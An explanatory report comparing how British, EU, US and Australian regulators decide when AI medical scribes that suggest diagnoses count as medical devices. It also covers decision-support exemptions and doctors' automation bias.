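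Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer, which paid nearly $1 million for an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and offered treatment options that included opioids. Practice Fusion had promoted the arrangement to the manufacturer by saying it would increase sales. The Justice Department also alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind various sponsored alerts, set the criteria for showing them and, in some cases, drafted their wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

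Federal certification rules already required record systems to offer some decision support, so alerts alone were not a surprise. Practice Fusion's system exceeded its accepted role when it began using an alert to serve a drug company's sales targets. The alert ran for about three years, and the doctors who saw it could not tell who had paid for it or helped to write it.

This was deliberate corruption, and no comparable case has come to light among AI scribes. It is still relevant to them because it shows that people outside a company can see a feature and miss its purpose. It also shows how much a supplier can gain from adding recommendations to software that doctors already have open during every consultation. An AI scribe could add them less conspicuously, because a sentence in a draft note looks much more like the doctor's own thinking than a pop-up alert does.

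### What the Australian regulator found

Some of the best evidence on how far scribes have moved beyond documentation comes from Australia. The TGA spent 2024 reviewing how its rules apply to medical software and AI, and its public consultation drew 53 formal responses, according to Harradine. The TGA published its report in July 2025. Makers said their scribes were not medical devices because they only summarised. But users reported that scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not identified. The TGA concluded that such products might be on sale in breach of the law and called for a review of scribes.

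The agency based the word "frequently" on what users said. It had not tested the products at that stage and gave no counts. A user who sees an unexpected diagnosis in a note also cannot easily tell whether the maker designed the tool to suggest it, a template required it or the model hallucinated it.

The TGA then surveyed suppliers about their products. Its form, *Digital Scribes*, defined a scribe broadly as any healthcare software that puts clinical conversations or a clinician's dictation into writing. It explained that makers might have to stop providing a product that was likely to be a device, or remove the features that made it one. Answering was voluntary, so makers with such features had a reason to stay silent, though the agency also offered to help them comply. Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes* reported that the reviewers also examined public information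 and materials from developers.

The TGA published its *Digital scribe review outcomes* in October 2026, and Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) gives the main figures. The agency identified about 100 suppliers and received 40 responses to its survey. It then focused on the 12 most widely used scribes, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird, Microsoft and Abby Health. Eight of the 12 had functions likely to make them medical devices. The agency needed more information about two others and considered the remaining two unlikely to be devices.

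Choosing popular products made sense for a regulator with limited time, because a fault in one of them could reach many more patients. A department spokesperson had already told newsGP, in *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries*, that the review was giving priority to products in wider use. But the result of eight in 12 therefore cannot be generalised to the whole market. Smaller makers may be more cautious, or they may add riskier features to attract attention. The size of the market is also uncertain. A speaker in The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?* put the number of scribes at 200, but some suppliers may sell more than one.

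The count also covers only which functions a scribe has, not how they are used. A scribe with an insights button is among the eight even if doctors never press it, and the count does not measure the quality of the resulting advice. A likely device function does not prove that a product is being sold illegally, because Australia exempts some decision support software from registration. The fact that a company was among the 12 does not indicate its result.

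The review supports the view that many of these tools began without making recommendations and added them later. According to Information Age, the TGA noted that many were "originally designed and marketed to support transcription, documentation and administrative tasks". The agency added that some suppliers might not have considered the regulatory requirements before, which suggests that inattention is part of the explanation. It is harder to tell how fast the change happened. Information Age wrote in 2025 that most scribes did not yet suggest diagnoses or treatments, but it was describing scribes in general, while the review looked at the most popular ones.

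By the time the results came out, the TGA had announced a tougher approach. Tracey Duffy, who heads its product quality division, told a conference in August 2026 that the review had "moved into compliance action" against organisations whose scribes operated as medical devices without approval. The Medical Republic reported that she named "scope creep" among the agency's findings, along with AI that influenced clinicians' decisions and a lack of monitoring controls. She said action could follow over the next 12 months. As of early December 2026, no enforcement case against a named scribe maker appears to be public. The TGA may still have acted, because it prefers to begin with voluntary compliance, and a maker that quietly removed a feature after a meeting might leave no public trace. Harradine says the agency also plans to review health chatbots and decision support software whose makers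 have notified it that the software is exempt.

### Scribes on the British register

The British study *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* examined what makers tell buyers about their products. Researchers searched the web, NHS procurement portals and the MHRA's register between 1 and 15 November 2025 and found 118 products marketed as AI scribes for healthcare. Only nine explicitly claimed to be class I medical devices, and the researchers could definitely locate six of them on the register. The other three may have been registered under a company name that the researchers could not link to the product.

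By comparison, 88 products had a statement about data protection, although supporting evidence was rarely available. Makers evidently expected buyers to ask about privacy far more often than about device status. Comparing the products would have been slow, because 51 of them required contact with the vendor or a demonstration.

The preprint's four categories of access add up to 121 products, and its percentages seem to use that total instead of 118. Fifteen products were not accessible to UK users. Neither point changes the main finding that very few makers claimed device status.

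The low number of claims does not show that the other makers were breaking the law. The researchers recorded what makers said about their products and did not test whether the scribes made recommendations. When they collected their data, NHS England was also telling buyers that a summarising scribe was likely to be a device. The MHRA rejected that view in July 2026, so many of the unregistered products may not need registration now. This makes the register less useful to a buyer worried about capability creep, because an unregistered scribe might only record, or it might make recommendations its maker has not declared. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's own registry, so a buyer who checks it still depends on the maker to describe its product accurately.

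## Intended use: whose purpose counts and how it is proved

Regulators, like buyers, rely heavily on what a maker says about its scribe, because whether a product is a medical device depends on what it is for. A digital scale sold for weighing flour is a kitchen scale, but the same scale may be a medical device if a company sells it for measuring out children's medicine.

### Why purpose matters more than capability

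The preamble to the EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), states that software for general purposes is not a device, even in a healthcare setting. Many ordinary products can do medical work. A kitchen scale can weigh a drug, and a spreadsheet can calculate a dose. If capability decided what counts as a medical device, regulators would have to check both before anyone could use them. Language models would make the problem worse. Almost any general-purpose model can list possible causes of tiredness, so every office assistant that runs on one would need clinical evidence.

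Regulators also use a product's purpose to decide what to check. A weighing error of two grams will not ruin a cake, but it could make a child's dose of medicine dangerous. Likewise, a company that promises accurate notes should be able to show that they are accurate, but if it promises useful diagnoses, it needs evidence about those.

Laws outside medicine work in a similar way. The legal scholar C. T. Robertson, whom the FDA quotes in the Federal Register (2021), points out that American aviation rules do not apply to a car unless someone intends it to fly. Sometimes a seller's claim alone is enough to establish intended use. In 1963 an American court treated honey as a drug because its seller had promoted it as a cure for various diseases.

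Lawmakers can depart from this approach when a test based on purpose would leave risky products unregulated. The EU regulation also covers a list of products, such as cosmetic coloured contact lenses, whose makers claim only a non-medical purpose, because these products work like medical devices and carry similar risks. The list does not include scribes, but the European Commission can add new groups of products to it under Article 1(5).

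### The four tests

Everywhere, the maker's purpose is the starting point. The jurisdictions differ in what they accept as evidence of it.

| Jurisdiction | Central question | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | What use does the maker's own information describe? | Labelling, instructions and promotional material |
| EU | Much the same | The British list, plus sales statements and the maker's clinical evaluation |
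| US | What was the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling? | Statements, design, the way the product reaches customers, and knowledge of how they use it |
| Australia | How does the maker present the product, and how would a reasonable user use it? | Labelling, instructions, advertising, websites, technical documentation and presentation to users |

The British definition, which the MHRA reproduces in its guidance, lists only things the maker writes or says. It does not obviously cover what the software can do or what doctors do with it. The agency reads the definition more broadly. It considers a product's "intended and actual functionality" and tells makers to think about what a reasonable user would expect, given the product's design and presentation. This is guidance rather than law, so a maker could argue in court that only the listed materials count.

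The EU's definition of *intended purpose* begins in almost the same words as the British one. Its main addition is the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's own assessment of the clinical evidence for a device. A company that denies its scribe is a device will probably not have written a clinical evaluation, so the addition seldom helps a regulator prove that the scribe is a device.

The difference between the EU and British lists of medical purposes may matter more. The EU's list, which the patient education body EUPATI sets out in *The European Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (MDR)*, includes the prediction and prognosis of disease. The British list includes neither, although the MHRA uses both words when it explains its examples. So software that estimated the tired patient's risk of a stomach ulcer would fit the EU's wording more easily.

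The American rule, *Meaning of intended uses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, accepts much more evidence. It defines intended use by the maker's objective intent, which is the purpose an outsider can infer from the facts, whatever the maker privately intended. The evidence it lists includes the maker's statements, the "design or composition" of the product and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA added the words about design in 2021, but described the change as reflecting its existing practice.

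Several cases the FDA cites in the Federal Register involve sellers who said little or nothing about what their products were for. In one, the sellers allegedly offered unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The court reasoned that buyer and seller both understood the purpose from the setting, and that the missing labels might even strengthen the government's case. In two other prosecutions, judges told jurors to decide what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended.

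The FDA's reading has been disputed. Four dissenting Supreme Court justices observed in 2000 that the American statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed", but the majority left the question open.

Australia's TGA also refers to a reasonable person. Whereas an American juror infers what the seller wanted, the TGA considers "how a reasonable user would use the product", based on its design, functions, marketing and presentation. A maker might sincerely want doctors to use a chat box only for editing letters, even though any sensible doctor who saw it would also try a clinical question. That maker would have a stronger defence under the American test.

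The TGA's list of evidence also includes technical documentation, which could reveal a purpose that the advertising omits. If design documents showed that the software prompts its language model to list possible diagnoses, the maker would struggle to claim that the product only takes notes. However, the reasonable-user test appears in the agency's guidance, and a court would start from the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989.

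An individual doctor's purpose does not decide a product's status in any of the four systems. The EU's Article 2 refers to use "intended by the manufacturer". Under the American rule, the intent of packers, distributors and sellers also counts. A company that resold someone else's note-taker as a diagnostic aid would give it a new intended use and would have to supply matching labelling.

### What a maker's knowledge proves

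Makers often learn that customers use their products in ways the makers never advertised. Until 2021, the American rule required a maker that knew of such a use to provide adequate labelling for it. Reed Smith's *FDA Clarifies Evidence and Knowledge Requirements in Intended Use Final Rule* quotes part of the old wording, which applied even when a company only knew facts that should have alerted it to the use. Read literally, the rule could impose a legal duty on a company because of what its customers did.

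The FDA proposed removing it in 2015 but did not do so until August 2021. The agency's 2017 final rule kept a revised version, which set off what FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) calls a "firestorm". Industry groups petitioned against the rule, and the FDA postponed it and made a new proposal in 2020.

Under the current rule, a maker's knowledge is evidence of intent. But if a device is already lawfully on the market for one use, the FDA will not infer that the maker intends a different use "based solely" on its knowledge that healthcare providers use the device that way. One commenter on the proposed rule wanted the agency to delete "solely" because it implies that knowledge can count together with other facts. The FDA kept the word for that reason. If a company knew that doctors were using its device for an unapproved purpose and redesigned it to suit them, both facts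 could be evidence that the company intended that use.

This protection may not reach most AI scribes. In a Federal Register footnote, the FDA limits its position to products that already have at least one lawful medical use, and a scribe sold purely as office software has none. If the maker's logs record doctors asking for diagnoses every day, the maker cannot rely on the word "solely". It could still argue that the logs are weak evidence of its own intentions, but without the protection that the maker of an authorised device has. The difference is defensible, because an authorised device has met the legal requirements for at least one medical use.

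### When advertising is enough

In the MHRA's example 7, a scribe only summarises consultations, the same function as the product the agency leaves unregulated in example 2. But the scribe's maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", so the MHRA considers it a medical device. The TGA reaches the same conclusion in a nearly identical example.

The other two tests support the same conclusion, since both the EU and the US take promotional claims into account. In the US, the claim would prove a medical purpose but might not make the product a device, because the statute excludes some decision support software from that definition.

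A company can take its product out of regulation by deleting a sentence from its website. The sentence matters because doctors who believe it may trust the summary too much, which can affect patients. The company should also be able to prove the claim. An American appeals court, in a passage the FDA quotes, said that the rules on review before sale do not ban companies from making accurate claims but "require them to substantiate such claims".

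The weakness is that doctors who bought the scribe because of an advertised claim may go on trusting it in the same way after the maker deletes the claim. Susannah Jury's *When does an AI Scribe Become a Medical Device?*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, advises makers to review and control their marketing claims and buyers to keep watching the product's output. The advice to buyers is sensible because a maker can control its marketing claims without making its software any safer.

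### When a disclaimer fails

The scribe in example 6 has the opposite problem, because it does more than its maker's cautious description suggests. The labelling or promotional material presents it as an administrative aid and states that it offers no clinical suggestions. Yet a user can ask for "generated insights", or regenerate a summary with insights added, and receive possible diagnoses and treatments. The sales material discusses this feature, and an on-screen warning says that it is "not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment".

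The MHRA treats this product as a device. It does not accept a general disclaimer if the maker states or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations and online advertisements. To explain the example, the agency relies on the diagnostic features that the maker highlights in the user interface. The British definition does not mention user interfaces, but it covers promotional material, so the sales documents would support the same conclusion.

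The case would be harder if a maker kept the insights button but removed every mention of it from its sales material. The MHRA would probably argue that the words on the button are themselves labelling or instructions, which seems right, since they describe to the doctor what the software offers. The TGA has less need of that argument because it rejects disclaimers both where the maker makes medical claims and where the product has "features consistent with a medical device".

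The FDA applied the same idea to a fitness wristband in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). The agency objected to Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates users' blood pressure daily. The company called it a wellness feature and said it was not for diagnosing disease. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It said that the company's disclaimers could not outweigh the product's design, which included a colour-coded gauge showing a target range. It also cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

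FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising* argued that the letter turned established precedent "on its head", because the FDA had inferred the feature's purpose almost entirely from what it measured rather than from what the company claimed. The criticism has some force, since a bathroom scale could be a medical device if every measurement that doctors use in diagnosis implied a diagnostic purpose.

The FDA then softened its position. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), the agency's January 2026 policy accepts a product that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse data if it does not refer to a disease and meets other conditions. WHOOP changed both the feature and its labelling. The FDA closed the case with a letter, reprinted in SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, saying that it does not intend to enforce device requirements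 against the modified version. In making this enforcement decision, the FDA did not concede that its original reading of the law was wrong.

Covington's account also suggests that a limit on use can help a maker when it is specific and fits the rest of the product. The FDA's examples include a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show the effects of food, if the maker expressly warns people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. The disclaimer in example 6 doesn't fit the product, because the scribe's maker sells the function it disclaims.

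### A product that answers only when asked

Suppose a company advertises its AI scribe as a tool for writing notes and letters and never mentions diagnosis. The product has no insights button, but it has a chat box for editing drafts. The doctor who saw the tired patient types "What could explain this?" into the box, and the software outputs that ibuprofen may be causing a stomach bleed.

Under the wording of the British definition, this scribe is probably not a device, because the maker has published nothing that suggests a diagnostic purpose. The MHRA's remark about a reasonable user's expectations supports the opposite conclusion, particularly if the box invites doctors to "ask anything". The EU's wording favours the maker at least as strongly, because its preamble requires software to be "specifically intended" for a medical purpose and the maker can say it supplied a general editing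 tool.

In the US, the answer would depend on facts the public cannot see. The FDA could ask why the maker left the input box open to clinical questions, whether its sales staff demonstrated such questions, and what its managers knew about how customers used the tool. A maker that had tracked how often users asked diagnostic questions and tuned its software to answer them better would have a weak defence, even if it had never advertised the function.

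The TGA would probably treat the chat box as a device function, as it does any chatbot that offers the doctor a new clinical conclusion. It also says that a scribe will meet the definition of a medical device "if it makes clinical recommendations". Australia exempts some decision support software, and the maker might still qualify, but an exempt product remains a regulated device.

| Product | Great Britain | EU | US | Australia |
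|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summariser that the maker says guides diagnosis | Device | Probably a device | Medical purpose | Device |
| Summariser with insights and a disclaimer | Device | Probably a device | Medical purpose | Device |
| Chat box that suggests diagnoses on request, with no medical claims | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Depends on design, sales and knowledge | Probably a device |

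The British and Australian regulators have published their answers on the first two products. The other entries are inferences from the legal wording and the guidance. On these readings, the tests agree whenever the maker has said something revealing about the product's purpose, but differ when the maker has said nothing and the evidence comes from the software or from how doctors use it.

### Misuse and unintended outputs

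The MHRA says that "user misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". A note-taking tool does not become a medical device merely because a doctor gets it to produce a diagnosis, or because its output includes a made-up one. The agency still expects makers to reduce the risk of reasonably foreseeable misuse. They should first change the design or add other protective measures, and only then consider warnings, which the MHRA ranks as the weakest form of protection.

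For a scribe, a design measure might be a filter that blocks requests for a diagnosis, or a check that every clinical statement in the note has a source in the transcript. Makers can also lock a function. The FDA may leave a locked function out of its review of medical software, but the company must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. A sentence asking doctors not to request diagnoses would be much less effective, since the software would still answer such requests.

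There are good reasons not to let misuse define a product. A maker needs to know before launch which rules apply, and it can't if any customer can change the answer later. All language models sometimes produce things nobody asked for, so a rule that counted every invented diagnosis would make almost every scribe a device. If learning about misuse created new legal duties, a cautious company might also stop reading its logs, which would make it less likely to find and fix the problem.

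But the maker decides what the software will answer, and it may profit when doctors find the answers useful. The risk to the patient is the same whether or not the maker's website mentions diagnosis. The FDA has long argued that if only claims counted, companies could escape regulation by making none. It cites a man who imported an ingredient of cough medicines and sold it for recreational use. Five of his customers died within four months. The substance was not a controlled drug, so prosecutors relied on the FDA's powers over products intended as drugs. A scribe is far less dangerous, but a maker that knows what its customers want and stays silent about it uses a similar strategy.

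The MHRA also cannot impose its expectations about misuse on the makers of ordinary scribes because, as Bristows points out, it has no jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device. These are the products that doctors are most likely to use beyond their intended purpose, because ordinary scribes offer no approved way to ask for clinical advice.

Bristows suggests two ways the expectations could still have consequences. The MHRA might treat a failure to limit the software as an implied claim that it has a medical purpose, which would make it a device. Or the failure might breach the clinical safety standard that NHS England requires suppliers to meet, and so lose the maker its NHS customers. The second seems more reliable because it does not depend on the MHRA inferring a claim the maker never made, but it protects only patients whose doctors buy through the NHS.

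The MHRA's rule is fair to a maker whose scribe occasionally invents a diagnosis or is misused by a determined user. It is much harder to defend when a company sees the same misuse every week and leaves the chat box unchanged. The American approach handles that case better because the company's knowledge of the misuse can count as evidence of intended use, alongside the product's design and how the company sells it. The MHRA's word "inherently" leaves some room to do the same, but the British definition still ties purpose to what the maker has published.

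## Advice a clinician can check: the exemption for decision support

An American company can sell software that suggests diagnoses to doctors without the software counting as a medical device. Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device in December 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. A scribe that only takes notes can probably rely on the exemptions for administrative support or patient records, but one that makes recommendations needs the exemption for clinical decision support. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

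Congress exempted decision support only if the clinician can see the reasons for a recommendation and reach their own view of it.

### The four criteria

The rule is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A function must meet all four of its criteria, and one product can contain both exempt functions and device functions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads them. In plain terms, the maker must intend the following:

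1. The function does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
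4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

Version 4 of the scribe for the tired patient adds to the note a suggestion that she may be bleeding, along with further tests such as iron levels. It probably meets the first criterion, because it works from a transcript of what people said. One of the FDA's examples of a device, however, analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. A scribe that analysed the patient's voice for breathlessness, as a possible sign of anaemia, would probably be a device for the same reason.

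The second criterion easily covers the patient's symptoms, her ibuprofen and a single blood count result, but it less clearly covers what a language model has learned about ibuprofen. The FDA expects general medical information to resemble published studies and guidelines, which someone has independently verified. A model learns from a vast amount of text that nobody has checked in that way. The guidance mentions AI and machine learning but not language models, so makers have to work this out themselves. A scribe that based its suggestion on a named guideline it had looked up would more clearly meet the criterion.

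Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts lists of options, including ranked ones. Its examples include software that uses a patient's symptoms to produce a prioritised list of diagnostic tests, so version 4's suggested tests should pass. The suggested cause is less likely to, because version 4 names only one possible cause and the agency considers "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" to be a substitute for the clinician's judgment. The recommendation must also go to a professional. If the scribe put the same suggestion in a summary for the patient, that function would be a device.

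The fourth criterion takes the most work for the maker to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and note any that are missing. For the tired patient, the scribe might quote the line about daily ibuprofen, link to a guideline on stomach bleeding, and note that nobody asked about black stools. Makers can use other methods if the doctor can still review the basis for the advice.

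A large training set does not satisfy this criterion. In one FDA example, a maker trained a tool on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The tool is a device because doctors cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the maker tested it on independent data, or which factors influenced the recommendation.

Version 4 fails the third criterion because it names a single cause, and it also fails the fourth if it gives no reasons. Its maker could fix both problems without changing the language model, by having the scribe list other causes of tiredness and show the evidence for each. The FDA would then regulate the scribe less, even though it would recommend more than the original.

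That result is defensible if the extra information helps the doctor judge the advice. Congress also allowed the government to bring an exempt function back under device law, after notice and a period for comment, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance dates from September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of it, despite the title. The 2022 text was stricter than many companies had expected. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Final Guidance* (2022) noted that earlier drafts had contained little about the third criterion and most stakeholders had read that criterion broadly. The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced it on 29 January to delete leftover references to urgent decisions.

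| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendations | Fail criterion 3 | Still fail it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria | Enforcement discretion |
| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | The same policy can cover them, as with some longer-term scores | Enforcement discretion |
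| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 | New interpretation, with little practical effect |
| Information about the patient | Must be of a kind that clinicians normally discuss | Can be less familiar if accepted sources support its relevance | New interpretation |

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's stated choice not to enforce requirements that legally apply. The FDA still considers software that gives a single recommendation to be a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), marked each example that benefits from enforcement discretion as meeting every criterion except the third.

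Guidance does not bind the FDA, so the agency could change either its interpretation of the law or its enforcement policy without asking Congress. A company that relies on the interpretation can still argue in court that its product was never a device. Its position is weaker if it relies on enforcement discretion, because it is then selling something the FDA already calls a device.

The new policy on single recommendations applies when "only one option is clinically appropriate". Version 4 would have difficulty meeting that condition, since tiredness has many possible causes. In one of the FDA's examples, software that normally offers several diagnoses may show just one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

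Other examples seem to allow more than the condition does. One is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although several antibiotics often suit the same infection. The condition is also slightly circular. To determine that only one option is appropriate, the software or its maker must already have made the judgment that the doctor is supposed to check.

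**Risk scores.** In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output. The 2026 guidance drops that sentence, but the change is in enforcement rather than in the reading of the law, since Faruq and Deoras still mark a score for future heart attacks and similar events as failing the third criterion. That score uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would continue to oversee it if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

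A scribe that estimated the tired patient's risk of an ulcer over the next five years might therefore benefit from the policy, if it met the other criteria. In Great Britain, a scribe would be in class IIa if doctors were meant to rely on its estimate.

The FDA used to consider a decision's urgency under both the third and fourth criteria, but now considers it only under the fourth. A function must meet every criterion to be exempt, so this change alone exempts no product from regulation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device because, in the agency's view, the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons behind it. If the tired patient had mentioned vomiting blood, a prompt to send her to hospital immediately would also be a device function.

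The FDA now reads "medical information about a patient" more broadly, which could help tools that use less familiar facts. The agency also relaxed its recommendations under the fourth criterion. It once asked for a summary of the software's logic or methods, but now asks for a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and warns makers against overloading doctors with information. A short explanation may well be more useful than a long one that goes unread, but it also gives the doctor less to check.

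### The drafted radiology report

One of the 2026 examples closely resembles an AI scribe. The software drafts a report summary from a radiologist's findings about an image and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist is meant to review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this function if it satisfies the policy's conditions.

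The agency would still oversee the software if it analysed the image itself, or if its recommendation used information that nobody could verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". Faruq and Deoras classify the use of unverifiable information as a failure of the second criterion, which suggests that a scribe drawing diagnoses from a general language model could fall outside the exemption even when a doctor reviews the draft.

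If the findings came from a GP speaking instead of a radiologist, the example would describe a scribe that adds a diagnosis to its note. The FDA has not said that the policy covers such a scribe, but a maker could reasonably argue that it does when the findings point to only one diagnosis. In Britain, the MHRA's examples include a similar report-drafting product, which it regulates as a device.

Under the US policy, adding one line of diagnosis can turn an unregulated documentation tool into a medical device without the FDA enforcing any of the duties that normally apply to such devices.

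### Australia's narrower exemption

Australia also exempts some decision support software, but exempt software remains a regulated medical device. The TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation* explains that the supplier does not have to enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. The supplier must still notify the TGA within 30 working days of supplying it, meet the Essential Principles, follow the advertising rules and report adverse events. The TGA can also order a recall. In the US, a function that meets all four criteria is not a device, so no such duties apply to it.

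In both countries the maker first assesses whether its product qualifies for the exemption. An Australian supplier can sell its product if it believes the product qualifies and has notified the TGA. The TGA then at least knows that the product exists and can include it in its planned review of exempt software.

As the guidance stood in September 2026, software had to meet three criteria to be exempt:

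- Its sole purpose is to provide or support recommendations to a health professional.
- It does not directly process or analyse medical images or signals from other devices.
- It is not intended to replace the professional's clinical judgment.

These criteria are similar to the American ones, but the TGA reads them more strictly. It does not count new diagnostic information, or a contribution to diagnosing a particular disease, as a "recommendation". For that reason alone, Version 4's suggestion of bleeding would not qualify for the exemption, though its suggestion of further tests might.

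In one of the agency's examples of exempt software, a GP enters a patient's age, fever, cough and throat signs into a program that calculates a published score for sore throats and lists the recommended treatments. Another example, a program that uses laboratory results to diagnose diabetes and suggest drugs, is not exempt, even though a specialist reviews and adjusts the plan.

The US and Australian exemptions differ most on AI. The TGA says that AI-enabled decision support "will not meet the exemption criteria", because a clinician must be able to follow how the software reached its recommendation. The FDA includes AI among the methods a maker can describe to satisfy its fourth criterion. A redesigned version 4 might therefore avoid device regulation in the US, but apparently not in Australia.

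The TGA's guidance on scribes is harder to reconcile with this. Under that guidance, a scribe that supports clinical decisions may be exempt if recommending is its only purpose, if it does not analyse information from another medical device, and if it shows how it generated each recommendation. Most scribes also write notes, so they would struggle to meet the "only purpose" condition unless the TGA applies it to each function separately. Nearly all scribes use AI, but the two documents might be consistent if a scribe used AI only to transcribe the conversation and then applied a published scoring rule to the symptoms. The TGA has not said so, however, and "AI-enabled" could cover that product too.

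The Australian government amended the exemption with effect from 1 November 2026. A notice on the TGA's *Updated classification rules for certain combination products* gives the aim as "greater clarity about when the exemption applies", which gives makers of AI scribes no reason to expect a wider exemption. In June the TGA marked its decision support guidance as under review to match the amendments, and it had removed that warning by September. Scribe makers should check their products against the amended regulation itself, since a maker that relied on the earlier wording could now be supplying an unregistered device.

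*How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, an opinion article in The Medical Republic, argues that most AI systems for clinicians fit the principle behind the exemption because the clinician makes the final decision. It objects to the TGA treating AI as ineligible on the grounds that its internal logic is a "black box".

The criticism has some merit because a doctor can compare a suggested bleed with the conversation and a guideline without understanding the calculations inside the model. But the TGA's rule is easier to enforce because officials do not have to decide whether each product's explanation is good enough. It also does not rely on doctors to notice when a persuasive explanation is wrong.

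### Whether doctors will check

The American exemption depends on whether the maker enables doctors to check the software's advice. A function can qualify even if a doctor never reads the reasons it displays. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to determine whether they meet the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the explanation, but it would have to include some bad advice to show whether they reject it.

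The agency acknowledges the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and distinguishes two kinds of error. One is following wrong advice, which would happen if the doctor investigated only the suggested bleed when the tired patient's symptoms came from a thyroid problem. The other is failing to act because no prompt appeared, which would happen if the scribe suggested nothing and the doctor overlooked the ibuprofen. A panel of reasons can help with the first error but not the second, since there is no recommendation to explain.

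In 2022 the FDA cited automation bias to justify its strict treatment of single recommendations. According to Innolitics's transcript, the agency said a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information. The FDA left that argument out of its 2026 guidance, where it mentions greater automation bias only in urgent situations. The new policy relies on doctors to review single recommendations, the kind the FDA previously thought they were most likely to accept too easily.

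The current guidance offers little evidence. The FDA cites one paper on automation bias, a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings about urgent decisions. The guidance gives no figures for how often doctors catch wrong advice, with or without an explanation. The agency may be right that the old policy was too cautious, but the guidance does not show this.

Even a tool that causes some mistakes can improve care overall. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, the software gives wrong advice about 10, and the doctor follows it in four cases that the doctor would otherwise have got right. Its advice about the other 90 is correct and prevents 12 mistakes that the doctor would have made alone. The result is eight fewer mistakes overall, but four patients are worse off because of the tool.

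Regulators need both results, because an average alone would hide those four patients and a test of only wrong advice would leave out the 12 who benefited. They also need to know whether the same doctors would catch more of the wrong advice if the software showed its reasons, because the American exemption is based on the assumption that showing them helps.

Measuring the software's accuracy is not enough to answer these questions. In a 2026 result on health chatbots quoted in Harradine's presentation, language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 95% of cases, but participants using the models did so in less than 35%. The participants also chose a correct course of action less than 44% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone. Harradine used the result to illustrate concerns about chatbots that advise the public. It is therefore weak evidence about doctors,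 who know far more about what to ask and what to doubt, but it does show that a person with an accurate tool can do much worse than the tool alone.

Time is likely to matter too. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because clinicians cannot review the reasons quickly enough, and its examples of exempt software assume that they have "sufficient time and training". A GP with a full waiting room may have only seconds to review a suggestion about a patient's tiredness, even though the case is not urgent. The FDA's reasoning would also apply to that GP, but its criteria depend on the decision, not the doctor's workload.

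### Errors that survive a signature

Doctors are also supposed to check ordinary notes, and regulators in Britain and Australia rely on that review when they leave simple scribes outside device law. The error rates that Blatti collected are for unreviewed drafts, so they don't measure how many errors doctors miss.

User surveys have the opposite limitation, because users can report only the errors they notice. The British doctors who reported frequent errors in August 2025 were reading at least some of their drafts closely enough to find mistakes, but a doctor who signs everything unread would report none.

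The number of edits is also an unreliable measure, since a doctor might correct the spelling of a drug and overlook an invented allergy. To count the errors that remain in a signed note, reviewers have to compare it with a recording of the consultation. They also need notes that doctors wrote without AI as a baseline, because otherwise they might blame the scribe for omissions that doctors have always made.

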